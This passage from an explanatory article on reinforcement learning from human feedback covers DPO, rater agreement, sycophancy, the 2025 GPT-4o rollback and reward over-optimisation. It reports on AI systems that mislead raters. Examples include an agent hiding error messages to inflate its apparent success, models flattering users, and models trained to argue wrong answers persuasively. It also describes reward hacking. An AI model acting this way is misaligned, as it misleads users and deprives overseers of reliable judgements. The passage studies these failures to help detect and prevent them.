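where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model chooses between two replies with equal probability, and their rewards are 2 and 1. With β = 5, the best policy gives the better reply 55 per cent of the time. With β = 1 it does so 73 per cent of the time, which is exactly the share of raters who prefer that reply under the Bradley-Terry model. With β = 0.2, the figure is 99.3 per cent.

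### Training without a separate reward model

Z(x) is a sum over every possible reply, far too many to compute. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round it by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both replies to a prompt, so it cancels. This means that the policy can take the place of the reward model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), an algorithm adjusts the language model itself to minimise, over all the comparisons,

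loss = −log σ( β · log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β · log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

where y_w is the reply the person chose, y_l is the other one, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns a difference into a probability. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the chosen reply and halved that of the other. With β = 1, this policy implies that 80 per cent of raters would make the same choice. With β = 0.1 it implies only 53 per cent, so the same data push the model further from where it started.

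DPO needs no reinforcement learning, and the model doesn't have to generate new replies during training. Rafailov and colleagues found that it did at least as well as the two-stage method in tests on controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

DPO and the two-stage method give the same result if the data are unlimited and both networks are flexible enough. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows how they compare when the networks are limited. If the reward model cannot represent the true reward but the policy network can represent the best policy, DPO does at least as well, because it does not rely on the faulty reward model. If only the policy network is limited, the two-stage method does at least as well, because it can learn the true reward and then find the best policy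 the network can represent. If both are limited, either method may do better. Such mismatches do occur, since one well-known system used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train a policy with 175 billion.

With limited data, the two-stage method can do better than DPO even if both networks are adequate. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the reward depends on only k of d features. DPO's error shrinks no faster than d/n, where n is the number of comparisons, while a reward model designed to pick out a few important features can achieve an error of about (k log d)/n. If 5 of 1,000 features matter, k log d is about 35, compared with 1,000 for d. The formulas leave out constants, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

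### What comparisons cannot determine

Adding the same constant to every reward raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the predicted choices between them don't change. Comparisons of such clips therefore cannot reveal the constant. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues show why this can matter. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every reward makes it gain 1 point per step instead, so the best policy is never to reach the goal.

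The constant is harmless when all attempts last equally long, because it then changes every return by the same amount. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem because they had removed early endings from their tasks for another reason. When a language model answers one prompt at a time, the added amount can even differ between prompts. Rafailov and colleagues point out that this changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy, since the model never chooses between prompts.

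Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that comparisons of complete attempts also leave some potential-based shaping undetermined. If all starting states have the same potential, the bonuses change the total of every attempt by the same amount, so they affect neither the comparisons nor the best policy. A larger gap is that the comparisons contain no information about events that could not happen during training. If a robot moves to a building where such events can happen, its reward for them depends on how the network happens to generalise.

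Raters' mistakes are useful because they can reveal how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0 points or a gamble with an even chance of winning r points or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if r is 11 but not if r is 9. Raters who compare the outcomes and never make a mistake prefer the win to the safe option and the safe option to the loss in both cases, so their choices don't show whether the agent should gamble. If raters err more often when two outcomes are close in value, how often they disagree reveals the size of the gap. But this works only if people err in the way the formula assumes. Skalse and colleagues stress that their results depend on the exact form of the errors and on unlimited data.

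### Do people judge outcomes or decisions?

The Bradley-Terry formula needs a total for each clip, and Christiano and colleagues, like most researchers after them, used the sum of the rewards within it. Knox and colleagues argue that people instead judge how good the agent's decisions were. They measure this by regret, the amount of return that the agent gave up during the clip. In a task without chance events,

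regret = V(start) − ( summed reward + V(end) )

where V is the return that the best policy would get from a given state. Suppose every step costs 1 point, and two clips of two steps each start equally far from the goal. In one the agent walks towards the goal and in the other it walks away. Both sums are −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The regret is 0 for the first clip and 4 for the second, since the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them. Putting regret in place of the sums gives a 98 per cent preference for the first clip, which seems much closer to what people would say.

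To test this, Knox and colleagues taught people recruited online to steer a delivery van around a grid and then had them compare clips of the van. They kept 1,812 answers from 50 people. On answers held back from fitting, regret had an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for a coin toss, so regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices well. Both models led to nearly optimal policies with about 180 answers or more, but regret succeeded more often with fewer. The researchers had collected some of the answers specifically to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than random actions when those answers were left out.

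The instructions may explain part of the disagreement. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to consider only what they saw in it, which amounts to asking them to judge summed reward. The van drivers had practised the whole task and knew what every event was worth, so they could more easily judge what a clip was leading to. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way and that training or the layout of the questions can influence how they judge.

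*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the two models agree if both clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance events. Two complete replies to the same prompt meet these conditions if the conversation ends there, but not if it continues, because a reply can then be valuable for what it leads to.

A follow-up by Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, explains why the usual method works well even if people do judge decisions. In that case, the fitted function estimates the advantage rather than the reward. The advantage is how much worse each action is than the best one available, so it is 0 for the best action in every state and negative for the rest. Using the exact advantage as a reward is the same as adding potential-based shaping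 with the ideal potential, so the best policy stays the same and the agent can find it by looking one step ahead. But if estimation errors give a loop of actions a positive total reward, the agent may earn more by repeating the loop than by finishing the task.

More recent work has not settled the question. In *Residual Reward Models*, a 2025 robotics study, five volunteers compared clips with the summed reward displayed above each one. The study reports that, for one kind of comparison, most of them chose the clip with the lower sum because the other looked clumsy or indirect. This is evidence against summed reward, but it comes from very few people and does not show that regret is the right alternative. The regret model also requires raters to know what the best possible play would achieve. *SP3O* (2026) proposes an intermediate model, in which raters only need to understand how the agent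 they are watching is likely to continue.

### Is learning from comparisons harder?

A comparison contains less information than a reward, because it shows only which of two attempts is better, whereas their rewards also show how good each one is. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) nevertheless prove in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that, under certain conditions, an agent that learns from comparisons needs no more practice than one that sees the rewards.

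Their proof converts an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm into one that uses comparisons. The converted algorithm picks one attempt as a reference and keeps a list of all the reward functions that fit the answers so far. For each new attempt whose reward it needs, it checks whether the listed functions give roughly the same figure for how much better the attempt is than the reference. If they do, it uses that figure without asking anyone. Otherwise, it asks people to compare the two attempts many times and converts the share who prefer the new one into a difference in reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, for instance, 73 per cent converts to a difference of 1. It then removes the functions that do not fit this result. The number of questions therefore depends on how complicated the reward might be, and not directly on how long the agent practises.

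The proof requires the true reward to be on the list at the start and the original algorithm to tolerate small errors in the reward. It also requires that the formula linking differences in reward to choices is known, and that people's choices keep responding to those differences however large they get. Wang and colleagues prove that the last two assumptions cannot simply be dropped, because the best policy can be impossible to identify if there are even two candidate formulas or if raters never make mistakes.

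"No more practice" also does not mean little work for people. For a small environment with S states, A actions and attempts of H steps, the proof gives these limits, leaving out constants and logarithms:

attempts: H³SA / ε²

comparisons: H²S²A² / (α²ε²)

Here ε is the acceptable shortfall in return, and α is the smallest slope of the curve that turns differences into probabilities, which is at most one quarter for the Bradley-Terry model. With 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the limit on comparisons is at least 640 times the limit on attempts. These are worst-case guarantees. In practice, the raters of 2017 judged less than 1 per cent of what their agents did. The theorem shows that comparisons need not slow the agent down, but not why so few were enough. *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (2024) attributes the low number to the efficiency of reward learning itself.

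Wang and colleagues also consider preferences that no reward can explain. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no three reward values can fit all of these preferences. The researchers therefore look for a von Neumann winner instead of a best policy. This is a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other policy, and one always exists. If A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, the von Neumann winner picks each a third of the time, as in rock, paper, scissors. When people's choices depend only on how the attempts end, two copies of a learning algorithm can find this policy by competing for the raters' approval, which is a form of self-play judged by people.

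### Raters who differ

The formula so far treats all raters as identical. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in their review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, describe a common extension that multiplies the difference in reward by a number representing the rater's reliability. A rater with reliability 0 guesses at random, while one with reliability 3 picks the better of two replies 95 per cent of the time when the two rewards differ by 1.

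Suppose each of these two raters gives half the answers. About 73 per cent of the answers then favour the better reply when the rewards differ by 1, and about 75 per cent do when they differ by 2. A reward model that treats the raters alike would estimate these differences as 0.98 and 1.09, so the second would appear only slightly larger than the first instead of twice as large. Assuming that 10 per cent of answers are random reduces this kind of error, but 10 per cent is far too low here.

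Reliability also affects which questions are worth asking and whom to ask. Other things being equal, the information in an answer is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that the rater picks the first option. A pair with an even split therefore gives about five times as much information as one where the rater has a 95 per cent chance of picking a particular option. Some methods in the review choose the pair and the rater together. Measuring how far to trust the fitted reward is harder. Statisticians can calculate margins of error for the ratings of a fixed set of chess players, but a language model keeps producing replies that nobody has compared, and the review lists valid margins for these replies as a largely open problem.

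Liu, Shi and Sun argue that researchers must also decide what to estimate. It could be the average reward across all raters, a separate reward for each group or person, or a compromise that no group would find too bad. Estimating more than the average requires information about who gave each answer. PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models, includes this information.

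## What human raters can and cannot judge

The raters behind a reward model range from paid specialists to anonymous visitors to a website. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a carefully rated dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions judged its 40,000 pairs of replies, with three to five people judging each pair. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, raters of code needed experience as software engineers, and raters of languages other than English had to be fluent in them. Each rater read a conversation and two possible replies, then chose one of six options from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or rejected both. They also gave their reasons in a sentence or two. They could search the internet but not use a language model.

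Other developers ask less of raters. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users compare replies from two models and vote for one. For HH-RLHF, an early dataset from the AI company Anthropic, crowdworkers picked the reply they would find more helpful if they had written the request themselves. Some projects ask raters to score each reply separately, or to say whether it meets a written criterion. Raters can also write or correct replies, but Liu, Shi and Sun point out that comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

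Comparing two replies is also easier than scoring them. To score consistently, a rater has to remember what a 3 out of 5 meant an hour ago, and different raters have to mean the same thing by it. A strict rater and a lenient one can score the same two replies differently and still agree on which is better.

### How often raters agree

Two people who guess at random between two replies agree half the time, so researchers usually correct for chance. The most common measure is kappa:

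κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 experts compared AI-written research reports, with three experts judging each of 5,651 pairs. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was therefore (0.714 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.43. It was 0.50 for reports on law and regulation and 0.35 for reports on the arts.

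NVIDIA's dataset has a far higher kappa of 0.89, calculated after heavy filtering and with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Wang and colleagues kept only the three closest votes for each pair, and dropped the pair if even those were more than 2 points apart. Suppose five raters give −3, −1, 1, 2 and 2, where negative numbers favour the first reply. The filter keeps 1, 2 and 2, and the dataset records that the second reply is better. Two of the five raters preferred the first reply, one of them strongly, but the kappa would not count their votes.

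The effect can be large. For the comparisons in an earlier NVIDIA dataset, HelpSteer2, the published kappa is 0.878 over 9,125 pairs. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) calculated 0.389 for about 12,000 pairs from the same source, and 0.268 for another dataset, MultiPref. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports a kappa of 0.706 for helpfulness scores after similar filtering, lower than the 0.878 for comparisons. This is only weak evidence that raters agree more on comparisons than on scores, because the scales and filters differed.

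People do not always agree with themselves either. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared replies that drew on remembered details about the user, then repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same reply both times in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74 per cent when they had first called one reply much better and 59 per cent when they had called it only slightly better. The sample is small, but raters this inconsistent cannot agree very closely with anyone else.

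Even expert raters disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by physicians on whether an AI system's answer to a health question met a written criterion. The physicians split on 22.5 per cent of cases. Differences in strictness between physicians were not the main cause, since who the physician was explained only 2.4 per cent of the variation in verdicts. Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of a split by about 2.5, whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer questions might therefore reduce disagreement, but only modestly, because this factor explained about 3 per cent of the variation.

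Raters can agree with each other and still be wrong. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions can bias all the raters in the same way. For example, if they all work to the same tight deadline, they may all favour the reply that is quicker to read, and measuring their agreement would not reveal the bias.

### Work that raters cannot see

OpenAI reported that adding depth lines to the camera view dealt with the problem of a robot hand only appearing to grasp an object, but it gave no figures for how often people mistook this for a real grasp before or after the change.

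Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF teaches an agent that knows more than its rater. In their model, the rater sees some observations o, considers each course of events s that could have produced them, and judges the average return:

G_obs(o) = Σ B(s|o) · G(s)

Here G(s) is the true return and B(s|o) is the probability the rater assigns to s after seeing o. Ordinary RLHF treats these judgements as if the rater had seen everything, so it trains the agent to do whatever looks best to the rater.

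One of their examples is an agent that installs software while the rater sees only a log. Suppose a working installation is worth 10, a failed one −5 and no attempt 0, and half of all attempts succeed. The agent can suppress error messages, which lowers the value by 1 because it makes later problems harder for the user to trace. An attempt is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 on average if the agent reports errors openly, and 1.5 if it suppresses them.

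But if the agent suppresses the errors from a failed attempt, the log looks as if it never tried. A rater who puts the chance of a concealed failure at 10 per cent values such a log at 0.1 × −6 = −0.6. If the rater also credits every successful installation with the full 10, suppressing errors appears to be worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 4.7, and the agent learns to do it. Open reporting would look better only if the rater put the chance of a concealed failure above 83 per cent.

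Lang and colleagues say that a policy shows deceptive inflation when it looks better to raters than the best policy does and they overestimate it by more. The opposite fault is overjustification, in which the agent gives up some real value to keep raters from underestimating it. For example, an agent may produce a long log that the user doesn't want, because a sceptical rater would mistake a silent success for no attempt. Lang and colleagues prove that if each course of events always produces the same observations, and the policy that looks best is not the best one, then that policy must show at least one of these faults compared with a truly best policy that does not look best.

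If developers know what raters believe when they see only part of what happened, they can correct for those beliefs. In four toy cases with a simulated rater, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. A version that modelled the rater's partial view found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth case, a successful installation left the same log whether or not the agent had suppressed errors, so no number of comparisons could distinguish the two behaviours. The method was also given the simulated rater's exact beliefs, which nobody knows for real people. Letting raters inspect the machine itself would be simpler where they have the time.

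Raters who read only an agent's written answer may be unable to tell how it did the work. In a small study for *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers read 29 matched pairs of sessions and judged, from the text alone, whether an AI system had actually followed instructions about how to do its work. Their majority vote recognised none of the 15 compliant responses, and their kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.13. The task was deliberately difficult, but raters who see only an agent's final report are in much the same position.

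### Replies that agree with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to tell users what they want to hear even when it is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its origin in human judgements. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of replies from the HH-RLHF dataset for 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, and then predicted the crowdworkers' choices from the labels. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors, but its effect was modest. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and the crowdworkers also favoured truthful replies.

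For each of 266 misconceptions, crowdworkers compared two replies to a user who held it. One corrected the user and explained why, and the other agreed persuasively. The crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. The reward model for Claude 2, Anthropic's assistant at the time, scored the agreeable reply above a correction without an explanation 95 per cent of the time. It also scored the agreeable reply above an explained correction for almost half of the hardest misconceptions.

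Those models are now several generations old, and research from 2026 gives a more qualified picture of the raters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deserved from undeserved agreement with the user's claim. The researchers used a language model to grade replies from three datasets. The third, Community Alignment, has raters in five countries and aims to capture diverse values. The last column below gives the share of pairs in which the preferred reply was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

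| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right. When users made false claims about moral or personal matters, the difference was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that how each project chose and instructed its raters may partly explain this variation. The datasets also contain different conversations, so comparing them is not a controlled test of the instructions.

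NVIDIA told its raters to concentrate on substance, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found that only 1.4 per cent of their written reasons mentioned factors related to sycophancy. That is encouraging, but raters may not notice, or admit, that they preferred a reply because it agreed with the user.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that even a slight preference for agreement can have a large effect after training. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 20 per cent of the time, and 62 per cent of raters prefer agreement to correction. Under the Bradley-Terry model, agreement receives about 0.5 more reward than correction. If β, the weight of the KL penalty, is 0.2, the best policy multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.5 / 0.2), or about 12, and agrees 75 per cent of the time.

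Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreement over correction, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. When the researchers sampled several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy increased on those questions and decreased on the others. Human feedback can therefore teach a model to correct people as well as to flatter them.

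They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false claim. They prove that the right penalty stops sycophancy from rising while changing the trained policy as little as possible, but they have not tested this minimal version in training. The penalty also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult even for experts. For *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated replies to people seeking emotional support. The agreement between their ratings (kappa) was 0.80 on how much a reply soothed the user but only 0.40 on how much it endorsed the user's view.

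### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because the update had made the model noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, fuelled their anger, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April.

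The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company noted that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. The button-based reward is a likely cause, but this is unproven because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI did not publish a test that separates the effects.

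The raters here were in a worse position than Sharma's crowdworkers because they were judging replies about their own ideas and feelings. Users' approval also misled OpenAI a second time, in a trial before the release. A small group of users liked the new model, and it did well on the standard tests. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy, and the company released the model based on the users' reactions.

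OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before releases and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Neither statement reports how much these changes help. Long-term satisfaction seems a better measure than an immediate reaction, because by then users have had time to find out whether the advice was good.

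### Persuasive wrong answers

Raters may also accept an answer because training has made it more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on questions with known answers. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

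For the reading task, the researchers trained the model with two reward models, one based on human judgements of arguments about such passages and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena. In all three experiments, people approved the model's answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often after training, but the answers became hardly any more accurate.

| Task and reward | All judgements that were wrong, before → after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before → after |
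|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Guessing between two possible answers would be wrong half the time, so the evaluators, with an error rate of 58.5 per cent, did worse than chance. Their effort had not dropped, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work.

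The trained model had learned to invent more plausible evidence and to argue consistently for one answer. The earlier model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running a few simple tests. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 27 per cent of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58 per cent of the full set but often failed the evaluators' first test.

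In the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to fit a reward model to them, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how their evaluators worked. The language models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and dated from 2023 and 2024, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The evaluators had too little time to check a well-made argument, and that difficulty does not depend on the model's age.

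Giving raters more time is one remedy. The correct answers to the reading questions came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. When Wen and colleagues trained models on these answers instead, the models became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often. Specialist raters may also help. According to Wang and colleagues, reward models trained on NVIDIA's data beat the previous best results on two benchmarks by about 10 percentage points. But the dataset was also larger and more varied than its predecessor, so the gain cannot be attributed to the specialists alone.

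A different approach is to give raters AI tools. In a critique, a language model lists possible mistakes in an answer, and the rater checks them. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and the rater chooses between them. Both methods are based on the idea that checking an objection is easier than finding it, although a model can raise false objections or defend a wrong answer well. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most studies of such tools had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors. They tested a detector that looked for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on the models in their own study.

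In a later experiment, reported in *Confirmation bias* (2025), two groups of people were asked to check long answers from GPT-4 by searching online. One group also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to research the claims in its answers. The study concludes that it is not easy to help people when they can already see the output of a system that is usually right.

### When raters want different things

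Raters sometimes disagree even though none of them has made a mistake. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three communication experts each made 1,050 judgements about supportive conversations. They mostly agreed, but the paper considers their remaining differences reasonable and argues against treating an expert's label as the one correct answer. The experts who compared research reports also agreed less about the arts and daily life than about law and science, as one would expect if some of their disagreement came from taste.

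Asking raters the same question twice helps to separate differences in values from carelessness. If two raters disagree and each gives the same answer a week later, they probably want different things. If their answers change, the disagreement was at least partly noise. Most datasets record each judgement only once, so they cannot be used to tell the two apart. In HealthBench, physicians' lasting differences of opinion about particular cases are mixed with their lapses of attention.

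A single reward for everyone treats raters' mistakes and their differences in taste the same way, and training can make the model produce a narrow majority's choice almost every time. If 60 per cent of raters prefer short replies and 40 per cent prefer detailed ones, the short reply earns about 0.4 more reward. With β at 0.1, a model that starts out giving each half the time ends up giving the short reply 98 per cent of the time. That is the right result if the 40 per cent misread the question, but not if they just like detail.

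Averaging can also hide a good compromise. Suppose half the raters rank three replies in the order A, C, B and the other half in the order B, C, A. Each reply wins half its comparisons against each of the others, so all three get the same reward, even though C is the only one nobody ranks last.

Filtering out disagreement, as NVIDIA did, makes this worse if the outlying votes reflect real preferences. NVIDIA acknowledged in *HelpSteer2* that raters can differ because of individual taste, and tried to balance this against the noise when deciding how much disagreement to allow. Other researchers keep the full range of views. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 scores for each of 750 replies to open-ended questions, enough to show whether a reply with a middling average seemed mediocre to everyone or was loved by half the raters and hated by the rest.

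Crowdworkers in particular can disagree widely. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers judged how well AI assistants support people's control over their own decisions, and each worker's ratings agreed only weakly with the average of the others (0.32 on a scale similar to kappa). The researchers suspected that limited knowledge and haste caused the disagreement more than conflicting values did, because they tended to side with an AI judge when they reviewed cases where it and the crowd differed.

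### Testing the raters

Before using a person's judgement as a reward, a developer should check whether that person can, in the time allowed, tell good work from work that only looks good. Where a correct answer exists, the developer can find out by experiment. The developer collects answers that better-informed people have already checked without a time limit, including convincing failures written by the model being trained. Raters then judge these answers with their usual screen, instructions and deadline, and the developer counts how many failures they accept.

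Wen's readers accepted 41 to 47 per cent of the wrong answers before the model's training and 65 to 70 per cent afterwards, so a developer has to retest whether raters can recognise bad output as the model changes. Almost anyone could judge a backflip, but a user might misjudge praise of their own business plan, however much time they had.

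## What happens when a reward is optimised too hard

A reward model fitted to raters' choices would only approximate what they want, even if they never made a mistake. Training reinforces whatever behaviour the model scores highly. At first this usually improves the real result too. Over-optimisation begins when further training raises the score but makes the real result worse.

Learned and programmed rewards can both fail in this way, but for different reasons. A reward model is least reliable on behaviour unlike anything people compared. It scores some of this behaviour too highly, and training then pushes the agent towards it. A programmed reward computes exactly what its designers wrote, but the agent can exploit any difference between that and what they wanted, as the boat in CoastRunners did.

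### The rise and fall of the true reward

To study over-optimisation, researchers need to know the true reward throughout training, and asking people each time would cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then trained a language model on a proxy's scores alone and recorded its gold score as training went on.

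The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

true reward = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. A true reward of 0 means that the policy is no better than when it started. α sets the size of the early gains, and β sets how quickly they wear away.

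Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25. The true reward is 3.0 at d = 5, peaks at 5.0 near d = 20, falls to 3.1 at d = 40 and returns to zero near d = 55. The peak is where the slope of the curve, α − β − β log d, is zero, so log d = α/β − 1 = 3 and d = e³. The true reward returns to zero when log d = α/β = 4, so d = e⁴. Whatever the values of α and β, the distance at which the true reward returns to zero is e (about 2.7) times the distance at which it peaks.

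A small reduction in β can therefore raise the peak true reward substantially. With β = 0.2, the peak moves to d = 55, where the true reward is 10.9, more than twice the earlier best. In the experiments, larger reward models had a lower β and almost the same α. More comparisons also helped, but reward models fitted to fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n, in which the language model writes n replies and the proxy picks one. The curve for this method was d(α − βd). They chose the formula from results with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other.

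### Why the true reward falls

Random error in the proxy would not by itself make the true reward fall. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise follow bell curves of the same width. A reply that scores 2 points above average on the proxy can then be expected to be 1 point above average on the true reward. Choosing higher-scoring replies still raises the true reward, but only by half as much as the proxy score.

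Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies outside the range of the training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the data, so the reward model scores longer answers higher. The policy then writes answers much longer than any in the data, and the extra length no longer improves them. The researchers had seen policies do this in other experiments.

A feature that people merely happen to favour can also cause harm, even if every reply is of a familiar kind. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models this by splitting the reward into a reply's true acceptability and a spurious feature. Suppose the reward is 70 per cent acceptability and 30 per cent confidence of tone. A careful reply with an acceptability of 0.9 and a confidence of 0 scores 0.63, while a confident reply with an acceptability of 0.6 and a confidence of 1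 scores 0.72. With a KL penalty weight of 0.03, a model that starts out giving each reply half the time ends up giving the confident one 95 per cent of the time, and average acceptability falls from 0.75 to 0.61.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a real case of this kind at OpenAI in 2026. The company's reward model for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" persona scored replies that mentioned goblins and similar creatures above comparable replies that did not. Training made these mentions more common. OpenAI then trained new models on some of the replies, and the new models picked up the habit. A preference for overconfident answers would be much harder to notice than a preference for goblins.

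### Later tests of the curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of rise and fall in DPO and related methods, which don't use a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements standing in for the true reward, the 2022 formula had half the error of a quadratic curve based on KL divergence. A quadratic curve based on d did about as well as the formula, so the evidence for a rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for its exact shape.

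The 2022 experiments did not produce a clear rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In a simplified model, they prove that

gain in true reward ≤ σ √( 2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM) )

where σ is the spread of the true reward across replies, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because learning from comparisons resembles picking the best of many random draws. The best of 10 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above, so each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

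The formula also suggests that K should grow in line with log M, so ten times as many comparisons justify training for only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. Stopping at a smaller K wastes some of the data, and training to a larger one risks over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak true reward closely followed the square root of log M, but for the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well (it explained 99.0 per cent of the variation, against 99.2 per cent for the square root). The researchers selected or reweighted replies that a fixed model had already written, so the rule still needs testing in real training, where the policy's KL divergence grows much faster.

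A more serious limitation of all the gold-model experiments is that they measure the gap between a reward model and its labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people want. This second gap can grow too, as it did when Wen's evaluators accepted more wrong answers after the model's training. Actual quality may therefore peak earlier than these curves imply.

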